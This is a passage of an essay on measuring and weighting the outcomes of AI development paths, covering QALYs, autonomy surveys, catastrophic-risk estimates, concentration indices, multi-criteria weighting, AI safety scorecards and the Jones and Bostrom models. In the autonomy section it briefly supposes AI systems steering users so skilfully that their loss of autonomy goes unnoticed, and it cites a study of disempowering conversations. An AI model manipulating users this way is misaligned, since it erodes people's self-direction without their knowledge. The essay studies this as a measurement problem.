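Health economists measure outcomes in quality-adjusted life-years, or QALYs. A year in perfect health counts as 1 and being dead counts as 0 (Turner, Chua and colleagues, 2026, *Quality-Adjusted and Disability-Adjusted Life Years (QALYs and DALYs)*). A few states of health fall below zero because people consider them worse than death. One way to find the weight for an illness is to ask what people would give up to avoid it. Someone who would trade ten years with the illness for seven in full health gives it a weight of 0.7. Analysts then multiply the weight by the number of years, so two years at 0.5 make one QALY.

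Multiplying years of life by a quality weight works only if being dead, which has a weight of 0, is a real zero and not an arbitrary starting point. Suppose one treatment gives two years at a weight of 0.4 and another gives one year at 0.9. The second wins by 0.9 QALYs to 0.8. Adding 0.2 to every weight would be harmless on an interval scale, but here it reverses the ranking, and the first wins by 1.2 to 1.1.

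Langley, McKenna and colleagues (2020), in *Measurement, modeling and QALYs*, argue that the standard questionnaires behind the weights mix several dimensions of health and produce only an order, which cannot support arithmetic. *Health Technology Assessment Process for Oncology Drugs* treats the weights as an interval scale, which is the more common view. Calling them merely ordinal seems too harsh, since a person who gives up three years out of ten has stated an amount. But turning that answer into a weight requires assumptions, which Turner and colleagues call restrictive. One is that people would give up the same share of their remaining life however long it is. Another is that they don't mind risk, so a sure year is worth the same to them as an even chance of two years or nothing.

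Quality-adjusted life years (QALYs) are a good measure of the benefit from the cured diseases Amodei describes. They leave out lost jobs, higher incomes and everything else about a life that doesn't show up as health. The conventional version also counts every QALY equally, whoever gets it.

### Autonomy

The World Values Survey asks people to rate, from 1 to 10, how much freedom of choice and control they feel they have over how their lives turn out. The answers are ordinal, and treating them as cardinal requires the same assumption as it does for life satisfaction. Kaiser and Lepinteur checked other rating scales used in the five leading economics journals and found them no more robust than wellbeing scales. Renumbering the answers without changing their order can reverse 58% of the estimates about trust and 44% of those about political preferences, compared with 41% for wellbeing.

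A worse problem is that the question measures how free people feel. People who have never had much say may not miss it. If AI systems steered their users skilfully enough, the users would feel as free as ever, and the survey would fail to detect the loss of autonomy that is most important to catch.

Researchers are starting to adapt autonomy surveys to AI. *Autonomy for Older Adult-Agent Interaction* (An, 2025) describes planned questions for older people who use AI agents. They cover whether users feel able to direct the conversation, can change the agent's settings, feel supported in their health goals and understand the wider social implications. The answers would help agent designers but would reveal little about Fast or Paced, because a whole population could be happy with its agents while losing control of its government.

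The economist Amartya Sen and the philosopher Martha Nussbaum developed the capability approach, which starts from what people are really able to do and be. Sen contrasts a person who fasts with one who starves. Both eat equally little, but only the person fasting could eat. Nussbaum lists ten central capabilities, among them planning one's own life and taking part in political choices. She holds that everyone should reach a threshold level of each, so her thresholds work as limits. Sen declined to fix a list and wanted public discussion to decide which capabilities to include.

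This gets closer to autonomy than a feeling does, but it is much harder to turn into a number. A person who can do everything another can, and more, has more capability. But often each can do things the other can't, so the approach gives only a partial ranking unless somebody assigns weights to those things. Counting opportunities doesn't solve this, because a choice among twenty near-identical chatbots doesn't give ten times as much freedom as a choice between two. Statistics also mostly record what people did, not what they could have done. Neither method could establish that the gap between Fast's 60 and Paced's 70 is exactly 10 points.

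### Catastrophic risk

Catastrophic risk has the strongest scale type of the four outcomes. A 7% risk is three and a half times as large as a 2% risk, though either estimate may be inaccurate.

Under US aviation rules, failures that prevent a safe flight and landing should happen no more than once in a billion flight-hours. Engineers have a long record of flights and broken parts to work from. *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management* (Ziosi, Plueckebaum and colleagues, 2026) points out that there is no relevant history for loss of control over AI. It reports that AI developers mostly set thresholds for what a model can do, and use these as a proxy for the likelihood and severity of harm.

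Without a record, analysts can ask experts for probabilities, though Ziosi and colleagues say that the proper use and limits of this method remain underexplored for frontier AI. The way the answers are combined can also change the verdict. Suppose one expert puts Fast's risk at 2% and another puts it at 12%. The plain average is 7%, the figure in the example. The geometric mean of the odds, another common method, gives about 5%. Fast's safety score then rises from 30 to 50, and if the experts agree about Paced, Fast beats it by 260 to 250 with equal weights.

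Severity classes don't require probabilities. The EU's code of practice for general-purpose AI lets companies describe a risk as "moderate" or "critical", or pair a likelihood such as "unlikely" with an impact such as "high", though it also accepts percentages and sums of money. Such classes are ordinal, but people still number and multiply them. On scales from 1 to 5, an unlikely catastrophe might score 2 × 5 = 10 and a likely moderate harm 4 × 3 = 12, so the moderate harm ranks as worse even if the catastrophe would kill a million times as many people. Ziosi and colleagues warn that scores can compress uncertainty and create a false sense of precision.

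A single probability of "catastrophe" also doesn't measure how severe the catastrophe would be. A disaster that kills ten million people and one that kills everybody count as the same event if both meet the threshold.

Régis, Tiedrich and Bérubé doubt that governments can wait for good estimates, because conclusive data may arrive too late to prevent harm (*How can policymakers manage AI risks under uncertainty?*, OECD AI policy site, 4 December 2026). They distinguish risk, where people can estimate how likely and how severe a harm is, from uncertainty, where they can't reliably estimate one or both. For example, we may know that AI can help with certain cyberattacks without knowing how many more attacks an economy will suffer. They recommend that policymakers make society more resilient by reducing its vulnerabilities, keeping harm from spreading and preserving the ability to adapt.

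Carpenter (2026), in *We Don't Need to Wait for an AI Disaster to Estimate Its Costs*, has more confidence in numerical estimates. The US government has for years required insurers to price hypothetical terrorist attacks, and he wants it to do the same for the most severe AI risks. This seems worth doing, if only because people have to write down their assumptions to set a price. But unprecedented events have no historical record, so their prices will depend heavily on those assumptions.

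Resilience is a sensible aim, but somebody still has to judge whether Fast or Paced would leave society more resilient. The risk estimate may not need to be exact. With equal weights and the other scores unchanged, Fast beats Paced if its risk is below 6% and loses if it is higher. An evaluator who could never defend "7%" might be able to defend "more than 6%". If her two best experts say 2% and 12%, she can't defend that either, and she should report that the ranking is open.

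### Power concentration

Competition authorities measure market concentration with the Herfindahl–Hirschman index, which is the sum of the squares of firms' percentage market shares. If four companies own 40%, 30%, 20% and 10% of the world's AI chips, the index is 1,600 + 900 + 400 + 100 = 3,000. With a single owner, it would be 10,000. The US merger guidelines of 2023 treat a market above 1,800 as highly concentrated. Dividing 10,000 by the index gives the number of equal-sized firms that would give the same index, here about 3.3.

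The index is a ratio scale when it measures how unevenly companies hold chips. As a measure of power, it gives a ranking at best, because nobody has shown that doubling the index doubles anyone's ability to decide for others. Even the ranking depends on who counts as an owner. If the companies with 40%, 20% and 10% all answer to one government and the company with 30% answers to another, the index for governments is 70² + 30² = 5,800. The index also stays the same if all four companies multiply their chips by ten, even though everyone without chips falls much further behind.

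Political power needs a different kind of measure, such as expert ratings. The Varieties of Democracy project asks several experts on each country to rate matters such as press freedom, usually on short ordinal scales. A statistical model then estimates how strict each expert is and places the countries on a common continuous scale. This can be treated as an interval scale only if the model's assumptions hold. Because the project rates states, a company might gain power over people in fifty countries and barely change the scores until it damaged those countries' elections or courts.

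Democracy also has several dimensions, including elections, turnout, civil liberties and independent judges (Hedden and Nebel 2024, *Multidimensional Concepts and Disparate Scale Types*). A democracy index combines such dimensions into a single score, so anyone who uses one has already accepted an aggregation rule before choosing how to combine democracy with the other outcomes.

They also describe what happens when an evaluator has to combine measures of different scale types. She can discard information from the richer measures or add some to the poorer ones, which is arbitrary. A theorem by Anna Khmelnitskaya makes this difficulty precise. If the evaluator discards information, she might keep only the order on each dimension and give an option one point for every rival it beats. Paced would get 5 points, Fast 4 and Single 3. But Fast is already last on safety, so its risk could rise from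 7% to 70% and it would still get 4 points.

### Baselines, double counting and timing

Even with perfect measures, an evaluator has to decide what to compare each option with. Suppose today's world would score 30 for welfare, 70 for autonomy, 90 for safety and 70 for spread of power, for a total of 260 with equal weights. Paced is then 10 points worse than today. But if developers would race as in Fast whenever coordination failed, Paced is 10 points better than the world without it. The choice of baseline can change whether the best option counts as progress, but not which option has the highest total, because the same baseline is subtracted from every option.

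AI developers often judge a model by its marginal risk, the risk it adds to some baseline. Ziosi and colleagues found that some developers use human performance as the baseline, some use their own previous model, and some use what competitors have released. A baseline that moves can hide a steady rise in risk, which they call a "boiling frog" dynamic. If a company accepts up to one percentage point of extra risk over its last model, ten releases that each add half a point will all pass, and the total risk will have risen by five points.

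The four dimensions affect one another, so adding their scores can count the same effect twice. Concentrated power can reduce autonomy, for example, and a catastrophe destroys welfare. Someone who cares about the spread of power only because it protects autonomy should leave it out of her sum if the autonomy scores already include that effect. Single then has 190 points and Fast and Paced have 180 each, which moves Single from last place to first. Someone who objects to concentrated power even when it leaves people free should keep both scores. Similarly, if Fast's welfare score of 90 already allows for the chance of a catastrophe, its safety score counts the same deaths again. Scoring welfare on the assumption that no catastrophe happens avoids this.

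The date of measurement also matters. Paced scores only 40 for welfare because its cures come late. If its welfare score rose to 85 after twenty years and nothing else changed, its total would be 295, well above any total Fast could reach by improving its own welfare score.

A probability of catastrophe also means little without a time period. Suppose Fast's 7% covers twenty years and Paced's 3% covers only five. If Paced's risk continued at the same rate, it would reach about 11.5% over twenty years, making Paced more dangerous than Fast.

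Early measurements tend to make AI systems look better than they are, since developers often assess models before release and many harms appear only after other companies have built products on them. Power concentration is especially hard to measure early. Five years into Single, elections might still look normal in every country, even if the project already had a lead that nobody could undo.

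## Weighted scores and the trade-offs they fix

Even with good measures of all four dimensions, someone must decide how to combine them into a verdict. Multi-criteria decision analysis does this systematically by weighting scores and summing them. Ralph Keeney and Howard Raiffa published the first complete account of the method in 1976, according to *Multi-criteria analysis*, a manual for British officials. Governments have since used it for major decisions, including where to bury nuclear waste.

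The standard formula is additive:

*V* = *w*₁*v*₁ + *w*₂*v*₂ + *w*₃*v*₃ + *w*₄*v*₄

Each *v* is an option's score on one dimension, usually from 0 to 100, and each *w* is a weight. The weights sum to 1, so the total also runs from 0 to 100.

The scores should measure value, which can differ from raw performance. For an emergency call centre, going from 80 to 100 calls an hour might add 50 points, while going from 180 to 200 might add only about 10. Analysts draw the curve relating performance to value by asking for midpoints, such as the level whose value is halfway between those of the worst and best levels.

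The safety scores of Fast, Single and Paced omit that step, so every percentage point of risk counts equally. Suppose an evaluator thinks that cutting the risk of catastrophe from 10% to 2% is worth as much as cutting it from 2% to zero. A 2% risk then scores 50 instead of 80. Linear interpolation between her points gives Paced's 3% risk a score of about 44 and Fast's 7% about 19. Under equal weights, Fast now beats Paced by 57.2 to 55.9, although she has not changed any probability or weight.

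Keeney and Raiffa built on expected utility theory, which multiplies the value of each outcome by its probability. Under this theory, raising the probability of a given catastrophe from 1% to 2% counts the same as raising it from 20% to 21%. Anyone who accepts the theory should therefore use a score that changes linearly with the probability of catastrophe.

### When adding is legitimate

The additive formula works only if a person's preferences satisfy mutual preferential independence. The UK Government Analysis Function's *An Introductory Guide to Multi-Criteria Decision Analysis (MCDA)* (2024) defines this to mean that the trade-off between any two criteria must not depend on the level of a third. Someone who would accept one more percentage point of catastrophic risk for 10 points of welfare must accept the same trade-off whether autonomy is at 70 or at 5.

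Morton (2017), in *Multiattribute value elicitation*, uses a house purchase to explain the related condition for two criteria. Extra space is worth a lot to a buyer who gets the house cheaply, because she can afford to throw parties in it. If the house takes all her money, she can't afford the parties, and the extra space only adds cleaning. A fixed number of points for space can't describe her preferences, because the value of space to her depends on the price of the house.

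AI may produce a similar interaction between welfare and autonomy. *Who's in Charge?* (2026) found that conversations with a language model that had moderate or severe potential to disempower the user had a higher thumbs-up rate than rated conversations overall. A welfare measure based on satisfaction could therefore rise, at least in the short term, in conversations that put autonomy at risk.

Somebody might reasonably think that this kind of contentment is worth less than the same contentment in a self-directed life. Suppose she therefore multiplies welfare by autonomy and divides by 100. Ten extra points of welfare are then worth 6 points in Fast, where autonomy is 60, and 4 in Single, where it is 40. If she counts safety at face value, she would give up to 6 points of safety for them in Fast but only 4 in Single, and no fixed weights can reproduce both trade-offs. Single's welfare lead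 over Paced also disappears, since 70 × 0.4 and 40 × 0.7 both equal 28.

The ratings don't show that she is right. Someone who thinks contentment is equally good whatever its source sees no interaction here and can keep adding the scores.

Evaluators can often spot the problem in conversation. The Government Analysis Function advises them to take notice when people hesitate to state a preference because "it depends" on another criterion. One solution is to merge the criteria that interact. Morton gives the example of a house buyer who wants a park or a swimming pool nearby but doesn't much care about having both. The buyer should score "facilities for exercise" instead. Welfare and autonomy could likewise become a single criterion, such as how well people's lives go by their own standards. That would make it legitimate to add the scores again, but someone would still have to decide how contentment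 and self-direction combine inside the new score, and readers would be less likely to notice that decision.

### Setting weights by comparing swings

Morton thinks it is meaningless to ask people which dimension is most important when choosing weights, even though they can answer. Whether money or lives matter more depends on how much money and how many lives are being compared.

Swing weighting supplies the missing amounts. It goes like this:

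1. Fix the worst and best level on each dimension. Safety in the example runs from a 10% risk of catastrophe to none, and the other dimensions need ends that are just as concrete.
2. Imagine an option at the worst level on everything. Decide which one dimension to lift to its best level first, and give that swing 100 points. (Morton suggests picturing a fairy godmother who isn't sure how many wishes she can grant.)
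3. Compare each of the other swings with that one. A swing worth half as much gets 50 points.
4. Divide each number by the total, so that the weights sum to 1.

Suppose a voter picks safety first and gives its whole swing 100 points. She values the whole swing in welfare half as much, so it gets 50 points. She values the swings in autonomy and spread of power a twelfth as much as the swing in safety, so they get 8.3 points each. Dividing each score by the total gives weights of 0.6 for safety, 0.3 for welfare, and 0.05 each for autonomy and spread of power.

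When a group sets a weight, people write down their numbers before any discussion, and those with extreme answers explain them. Then the decision maker or a few participants who can take a broad view settle the weight. The group's weights may therefore be the preferences of its most senior members. *Multi-criteria analysis* treats whose preferences should count as ultimately a political question.

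A weight obtained this way applies only to the range of outcomes among the options being compared. In the manual's example, a family is choosing a toaster. The father cares most about even toasting, but all the shortlisted toasters toast nearly as evenly as the best one, so evenness gets only half the weight of a £12 difference in price. By the same reasoning, if every path of AI development carried a risk of catastrophe between 2% and 2.1%, even someone who feared catastrophe above all else should give safety almost no weight in choosing between them.

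Changing the ends of a scale therefore changes what a weight means. If the safety scale reaches zero at a 20% risk instead of 10%, Fast scores 65 for safety, Single 90 and Paced 85. With equal weights, Fast now wins with 68.75 against 66.25 for Paced, whereas Paced won on the old scale. To keep the old trade-off, the evaluator would have to double the weight of safety relative to the other weights, because each percentage point of risk now moves the safety score by 5 points instead of 10.

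### Three sets of weights, three winners

The table below shows the totals for three sets of weights on the original scales. The last column expresses each set as a trade-off that people can debate.

| Weights on welfare, autonomy, safety, spread of power | Fast | Single | Paced | Welfare points that offset one percentage point of risk |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.25, 0.25, 0.25, 0.25 | 60 | 50 | **62.5** | 10 |
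| 0.55, 0.15, 0.15, 0.15 | **72** | 58 | 53.5 | 2.7 |
| 0.3, 0.05, 0.6, 0.05 | 51 | **71.5** | 61 | 20 |

Hardly anyone has an intuition about whether safety should get a weight of 0.15 or 0.6, but many people would have a view on whether to accept an extra percentage point of catastrophic risk for 3 more points of welfare, once they knew what 3 points meant in cures and incomes.

Choosing equal weights means judging that 10 points of welfare make up for one percentage point of risk, so it is not a neutral choice. That figure is partly a by-product of ending the safety scale at 10%. *Multi-criteria analysis* describes adding up unweighted scores as a common misuse, because it assumes the criteria are equally important when nobody has established that they are. Equal weights put Paced ahead, but raising the weight on welfare from 0.25 to 0.29, and dividing the rest equally, is enough to put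 Fast ahead.

The formula is compensatory, so an option with scores of 100, 100, 0 and 60 would total 65 under equal weights and beat Paced, despite a 10% risk of catastrophe. (Outranking methods, a rival family, can let one very poor score count decisively against an option.)

### The analytic hierarchy process

Thomas Saaty's analytic hierarchy process derives weights from a person's verbal judgements of how much more important one criterion is than another, made two criteria at a time. "Equally" counts as 1, "moderately more" as 3, "strongly more" as 5, "very strongly more" as 7 and "overwhelmingly more" as 9, with even numbers for intermediate judgements. The reverse comparison gets the reciprocal, so four dimensions need only six judgements.

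Suppose someone finds safety moderately more important than welfare, and strongly more important than autonomy or the spread of power. She finds autonomy and the spread of power equally important, and welfare moderately more important than either.

| | Safety | Welfare | Autonomy | Spread of power | Geometric mean | Weight |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Safety | 1 | 3 | 5 | 5 | 2.94 | 0.56 |
| Welfare | 1/3 | 1 | 3 | 3 | 1.32 | 0.25 |
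| Autonomy | 1/5 | 1/3 | 1 | 1 | 0.51 | 0.10 |
| Spread of power | 1/5 | 1/3 | 1 | 1 | 0.51 | 0.10 |

The geometric mean of a row is the fourth root of the product of its four numbers, and dividing each mean by the sum of all four gives the weights. Saaty's own method uses the matrix's principal eigenvector as the weights, but the results are usually very close. With these weights and the scores already given, Single ranks first with 66.9, ahead of Paced with 62.5 and Fast with 50.7. The full process would also derive the options' scores by comparing the options in pairs.

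People find such comparisons easy to make, and the extra judgements allow some cross-checking, but decision analysts have several complaints. One is that the scale can make consistent answers impossible. If A is 3 times as important as B, and B is 5 times as important as C, then A should be 15 times as important as C, but the scale stops at 9. The person above is also inconsistent, since her answers make safety 3 × 3 = 9 times as important as autonomy by one route and 5 times by the other. The process allows such inconsistencies and averages them out.

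No theory establishes that "moderately" means 3, either. If it meant 2, and "strongly" meant 3, her same six answers would give safety a weight of about 0.46, and the verdict would change, with Paced narrowly beating Single by 62.1 to 61.8.

The most serious complaint is that people state the weights before anyone has set the scales. Morton rejects questions such as "How much more important is safety than welfare?" In the MACBETH method, people still answer in words, but they judge differences between levels of performance. The method also checks their answers for consistency and uses swing weights, which seems a clear improvement.

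### Rank reversal

Belton and Gear reported in 1983 that adding a new option can change the order of the old ones in Saaty's analytic hierarchy process. This is called rank reversal, and it can also occur in other methods that rescale scores based on which options are present.

Suppose we rescale each dimension so that the worst option present gets 0 and the best gets 1. With equal weights, Paced leads Fast by 0.70 to 0.625 when there are three options. We then add a fourth that scores 40 for welfare, 0 for autonomy, 0 for safety and 10 for spread of power. Nobody would choose it, because the other three all dominate it, but adding it changes the rescaled scores so that Fast leads Paced by 0.77 to 0.72.

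| | Welfare | Autonomy | Safety | Spread of power | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fast, before | 1 | 0.67 | 0 | 0.83 | 0.625 |
| Paced, before | 0 | 1 | 0.80 | 1 | 0.70 |
| Fast, after | 1 | 0.86 | 0.38 | 0.83 | 0.77 |
| Paced, after | 0 | 1 | 0.88 | 1 | 0.72 |

Adding the new option widened two of the scales. Autonomy now runs from 0 to 70 instead of 40 to 70, so Paced's 10-point lead there shrinks from a third of the scale to a seventh. Its 40-point lead on safety shrinks from 0.8 of the scale to 0.5. Fast's lead on welfare still fills the whole scale, because the new option is no worse on welfare than Paced. The weights stayed at 0.25 while the ranges changed, so the trade-offs changed without anyone deciding that they should.

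This gives an advocate of Fast an easy trick, which is to pad the shortlist with something terrible.

Fixing the ends of the scales in advance prevents it. On the original scales the fourth option scores 12.5, and Paced stays ahead of Fast by 62.5 to 60. Fixed ends require extra judgements about what the extremes should be, and they can make swings harder to imagine. *Multi-criteria analysis* suggests that zero could mark the lowest acceptable level, with anything below it rejected, which builds a limit into the scale. An evaluator who doesn't want a limit can let scores go negative, so that a 12% risk scores −20. She shouldn't cut the scale off at zero, because a 12% risk and a 70% risk would then get the same score.

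She could also keep the rescaling and redo the weights. The swing in autonomy has grown from 30 points to 70, so its weight should be multiplied by 70/30, and the weight on safety by 80/50. Paced then leads again, by 0.80 to 0.75. According to the manual, the choice between fixed scales and scales fitted to the options should not affect the ranking. This is true as long as the weights are adjusted to match the scales.

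### How AI scorecards weight their criteria

The Future of Life Institute's latest *AI Safety Index* (July 2026) grades nine AI companies on their safety practices, using 37 indicators in six domains that include risk assessment, current harms and existential safety. Seven experts read the evidence and give letter grades, though not every expert grades every domain. Each expert decides how to weight the indicators within a domain. The institute then averages the experts' grades for each domain and gives the six domains equal weight in the overall grade.

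When domains contain different numbers of indicators, weighting the domains equally gives their indicators unequal weight. Existential safety has four indicators and information sharing has ten, so if an expert weighted the indicators within each domain equally, one on existential safety would count two and a half times as much as one on information sharing. Putting existential safety in a small domain of its own may well be sensible, but that choice also affects how much each indicator counts.

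Anthropic scores 2.66 on a scale where an A is worth 4, and it would stay first under most weightings because it leads in five of the six domains. The weights matter more lower in the ranking. By letter grade, xAI in seventh place equals or beats Z.ai in fifth in every domain except current harms. A reader who gave less weight to current harms and more to risk assessment and safety frameworks could rank xAI above Z.ai.

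Z.ai ranks ahead of Alibaba Cloud by 0.88 to 0.87, even though its letter grades match Alibaba's in five domains and are worse in the sixth, governance. Presumably Z.ai's averages behind those letters are slightly higher. A difference of 0.01 grade points in scores from panels of experts who each chose their own weights is no evidence of which company is safer. The Future of Life Institute acknowledges a tension between letting experts weight indicators by judgement and keeping the grades consistent.

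A criterion that is missing from a scorecard has a weight of zero. The institute says its measures of current harm don't adequately capture some harms, including the concentration of power and the erosion of users' cognitive independence. Those are close to two of the four dimensions here, so a high grade on the index is weak evidence of good performance on either.

*An Instrument to Evaluate Governance Proposals* (Carvão, Adler and colleagues, 2026) presents a tool that reads the text of an AI law or policy and scores it on five attributes: safety and security, national security, civil and human rights, antitrust, and industrial policy. Each attribute has a rubric with published percentage weights. In the safety and security rubric, testing and evaluation counts for 25%, incident reporting for 15% and whistleblower protection for 10%. The tool shows the five attributes side by side on a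 chart and leaves the trade-offs between them to the user.

The team based the percentages partly on how prominent each theme was in 91 model policies, and adjusted them by judgement. Incident reporting, for example, was not prominent in the texts but had strong support from the experts they interviewed. Prominence is a reasonable measure of what lawmakers pay attention to but a poor guide to what matters, because lawmakers can neglect something important.

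The 24 experts found the weights too abstract to criticise as numbers. This is to be expected from the argument for swing weights, since nobody can say whether testing deserves 25% without knowing what its worst and best scores stand for. The scores measure how closely a policy's wording resembles the rubric's, regardless of whether a provision promotes something or restricts it. A bill that weakened whistleblower protection could therefore score well on whistleblowers. Carvão and colleagues state clearly that the tool measures relevance and not whether a policy is desirable, but a reader who sees only a high safety score could easily miss this.

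### Explicit weights and false precision

The main reason to write weights down is that people who don't are often using them anyway. Someone who says Fast is better than Paced may well have traded catastrophic risk against cures at a rate nobody else can check. *MCDA for Complex Public Decisions* similarly argues that scoring and weighting give structure to problems people would otherwise compare only in political or intuitive terms. Carvão and colleagues publish their code and rubrics so that users can enter their own weights, and they regard disagreement about the weights as a sign that the tool is working.

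A ranking lets people see when a decision departs from it, as happened in an American dispute over nuclear waste. Analysts scored and ranked five possible disposal sites, and the Department of Energy chose the ones ranked first, third and fifth for further study. Opponents filed 46 lawsuits, and Congress opened an investigation, which supported the analysis and found the department's decision process flawed. Keeney later looked for the best combination of three sites, since studying two very similar ones would waste money, and the fifth-ranked site was still not among them.

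Critics answer that numbers make guesses look like measurements. This seems true of much current practice. As Ziosi and colleagues point out, the science behind managing the risks of frontier AI has no stable consensus, and weights multiply whatever errors the scores contain. Carvão and colleagues themselves cite work on climate policy in which small differences in weights led to very different conclusions.

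A deeper version of the charge would remain even with better data. If Fast and Paced are on a par, as Chang might say, then a person may have no exact exchange rate between welfare and risk. If asked for one, she will probably give a number, and the formula will turn it into a complete ranking that she never held. Defenders of the method partly accept this. They say that people often form their preferences during the exercise, and that its purpose is to help them think. Morton even says that there is no right answer where objectives conflict.

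A report can answer much of the usual complaint about precision by publishing the exchange rates at which the verdict changes. If a point of autonomy or of spread of power counts as much as a point of welfare, Fast scores highest when people would accept an extra percentage point of catastrophic risk in return for less than 7.5 points of welfare. Paced scores highest if they would require between 7.5 and 60 points, and Single only if they would require more than 60.

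## Verdicts in a single unit: money, life-years or the probability of catastrophe

Someone with exchange rates between all the dimensions, such as welfare and risk, can state each option's total in one unit and no longer needs scores from 0 to 100. Economists usually choose money. Others judge AI development by the years of life it would add or take away, or by the probability that it ends in disaster.

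Cost-benefit analysis values each effect, including deaths, at what people would pay to get it or avoid it, and adds up the results. If 10,000 people would each pay $1,000 to avoid a 1-in-10,000 chance of dying, together they would pay $10 million to prevent one expected death. Economists call this total the value of a statistical life, and US agencies use figures of around $10 million or more.

### Economic growth against the risk of extinction

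The Stanford economist Charles Jones (2023), in *The A.I. Dilemma*, asks how much risk of extinction people should accept for the growth that AI may bring. In his simplest model, AI makes consumption grow by 10% a year, and each year of using it carries a 1% chance of killing everyone. Society only has to choose how many years to run it. Another year is worth the risk as long as

value of a year of life ÷ yearly consumption < growth rate ÷ yearly risk

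The right-hand side is 10% ÷ 1% = 10. In the US, a year of life is worth about $250,000 and consumption per person is about $40,000, so the left-hand side is $250,000 ÷ $40,000, or about 6, and society should start. The left-hand side rises as people get richer, because an extra dollar matters less to them and they have more to lose by dying, and society should stop when it reaches 10.

How soon that happens depends on how quickly extra consumption loses its value, which economists call the curvature of utility and measure with a number, γ. If γ is 1, every doubling of consumption adds the same amount of wellbeing, and society should run the AI for 40 years, which raises consumption 55-fold and carries a one-in-three chance of extinction. If γ is 2, extra consumption loses value so fast that wellbeing has a ceiling. Society should then stop after 4.5 years, with consumption up 57% and a total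 extinction risk of 4%. If the yearly risk is 2% instead of 1%, the right-hand side is only 5, and society should never start, whether γ is 1 or 2.

Jones also considers a one-off gamble. Adopting AI carries a risk of extinction, but if society survives, growth rises permanently from 2% to 10% a year. The table gives the highest risk worth taking in this gamble and in two more optimistic versions of it.

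| Curvature (γ) | 10% growth | 10% growth and half the death rate | Infinite consumption at once |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.01 | 35% | 57% | 93% |
| 2 | 4.9% | 29% | 7.1% |
| 3 | 1.9% | 26.5% | 2.6% |

If the wellbeing people get from consumption has a ceiling, even infinite consumption justifies only a little more extinction risk than 10% growth does. Longer lives justify much more risk, because lives saved from disease and lives lost to extinction are measured in the same unit and the ceiling doesn't affect them.

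Suppose Fast, Single and Paced would each bring 10% growth and leave death rates unchanged. With γ at 1.01, all three are better than doing without AI. With γ at 2, Fast's 7% risk is too high, but Single and Paced still pass. With γ at 3, none of them passes, though Single's risk is only a tenth of a percentage point too high. If AI also halved the death rate, all three would pass at every value of γ in the table.

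So a lot depends on γ, and it is hard to say what evidence would settle its value. Jones finds low values unappealing because, with γ at 1 or below, any risk short of certain extinction is worth taking for infinite consumption. Growiec and Prettner (2025) also point out, in *The Economics of p(doom)*, that the usual formula assumes the number describing how people spread their consumption over time also describes humanity's willingness to risk extinction. This is a problem because how much a person saves seems a poor guide to whether she would risk everyone's life.

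Houlden's extension of *The AI Dilemma* (2024) allows for economic growth without advanced AI. In this model, the case for accepting high risks is weaker because people still get richer if they forgo advanced AI.

Jones's equations leave out autonomy. Wellbeing in them depends on consumption and on being alive, so losing self-government counts as a loss only if it makes people poorer or kills them. Jones also assumes away power concentration by having a benevolent planner choose for everyone. Growiec and Prettner come closer to including power concentration. They note that a few people with an exceptional appetite for risk may make the decision to deploy AI, and they suggest that a γ of 1 or less would partly reflect this. Setting γ this way may help to predict what will happen, but it would be a bad way to reach a verdict, because concentrated power would be counted as a greater tolerance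 for risk and would make the gamble look better.

### How much to spend on making AI safer

In a later paper, *How Much Should We Spend to Reduce A.I.'s Existential Risk?*, Jones (2025) takes the arrival of AI for granted and starts from the $10 million value of a life. At that value, avoiding a 1% risk of death is worth $100,000 to each person, more than the US produces per person in a year (about $85,000).

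How much to spend also depends on how well the spending works. In Jones's main case, the risk of extinction over the next decade is 1%. He assumes that spending can remove at most half of that risk, and that spending a whole year's GDP would remove half of the removable part. The best policy is then to spend 15.8% of GDP every year for ten years. If the risk is 0.5%, the best share falls to 8.3%, and if it is 0.1%, the best policy is to spend nothing.

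Jones also ran the model ten million times with inputs drawn at random from ranges he chose. The best amount to spend averaged 8.1% of GDP, but it was zero in a third of the runs. The average is an incomplete summary without these zeros, which arise when the risk is small and spending does little to reduce it.

In *How Much Should Governments Pay to Prevent Catastrophes?*, Shulman and Thornley argue that governments should base their policy on ordinary cost-benefit analysis, which they think already supports spending much more on preventing catastrophes. Their main case puts no value on future generations. They think a democratic government couldn't use an argument from the long-term future, because it would demand extreme sacrifices from people alive now.

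Money seems well suited to this question because a government has to set a budget. But the calculation includes only the cost of a safety measure and the risk it removes. A programme of laboratory research and a system for watching every programmer in the country would count as equally good if they cost the same and reduced the risk of extinction equally.

### Life-years of people now alive

In *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*, the philosopher Nick Bostrom (2026) compares building superintelligence to risky surgery for an otherwise fatal condition, since everyone alive today will die of something. He rejects the comparison to Russian roulette. He measures outcomes in the remaining years of life of people who already exist.

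On average they have about 40 years left. Bostrom supposes that superintelligence could hold everyone's death rate at that of a healthy 20-year-old, about 0.07% a year, which gives a life expectancy of 1,400 years. If *p* is the probability that it kills everyone instead, launching it raises life expectancy when

(1 − *p*) × 1,400 > 40

This holds for any *p* below 97%. The limit is that high mainly because of the 1,400. If AI added only 20 years to people's lives, the same calculation would give a limit of 33%.

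The 97% applies to a choice between launching now and never launching. Bostrom also asks when to launch, since safety research can reduce the risk while people wait. But about 2.5% of people die each year during the wait. If the risk starts at 20% and research removes a fifth of what remains each year, his formula gives a best delay of about 3.2 years, by which time the risk is just under 10%. The best delay is shorter if research is very slow, because waiting achieves little, or very fast, because the work is soon done.

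The same model can compare Fast with Paced. Suppose Fast launches today with its 7% risk, and Paced launches later with its 3% risk. Fast gives each person an expected 0.93 × 1,400 = 1,302 years. Paced would give 1,358 if it launched today, but each month of delay reduces that. The two are equal when Paced launches about 1.7 years later, so if Paced took the "extra year or two" that Amodei wants for safety work, it would be better than Fast after a one-year delay but worse after two. Discounting future years by 3% a year raises the break-even delay to 1.9 years. If life after superintelligence is also twice as good as life now, the break-even delay falls to 1.1 years.

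In his fuller models, Bostrom favours developing the system quickly and then pausing briefly before deploying it, because he expects safety research to go fastest once researchers have the finished system to study. He would lengthen the pause if the system kept failing safety tests.

Autonomy could enter Bostrom's model only through a weight for the quality of life, and it would have little effect on the result. Suppose superintelligence ended self-government, and people minded so much that they valued each year of life half as much. The limit on acceptable risk would fall only from 97% to 94%, because 1,400 years at half value still count as 700. Bostrom also assumes that the quality weights are positive, so in his model no tyranny could make life worse than death.

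The calculation doesn't include power concentration, though it appears in his list of ways a pause could go wrong. For instance, a national security exemption could raise the risk of a coup, and the apparatus for enforcing a pause could push the world towards totalitarianism. These are serious worries, but he leaves aside the outsize gains that might go to the country or people who launch superintelligence, so a reader could conclude that only pauses concentrate power.

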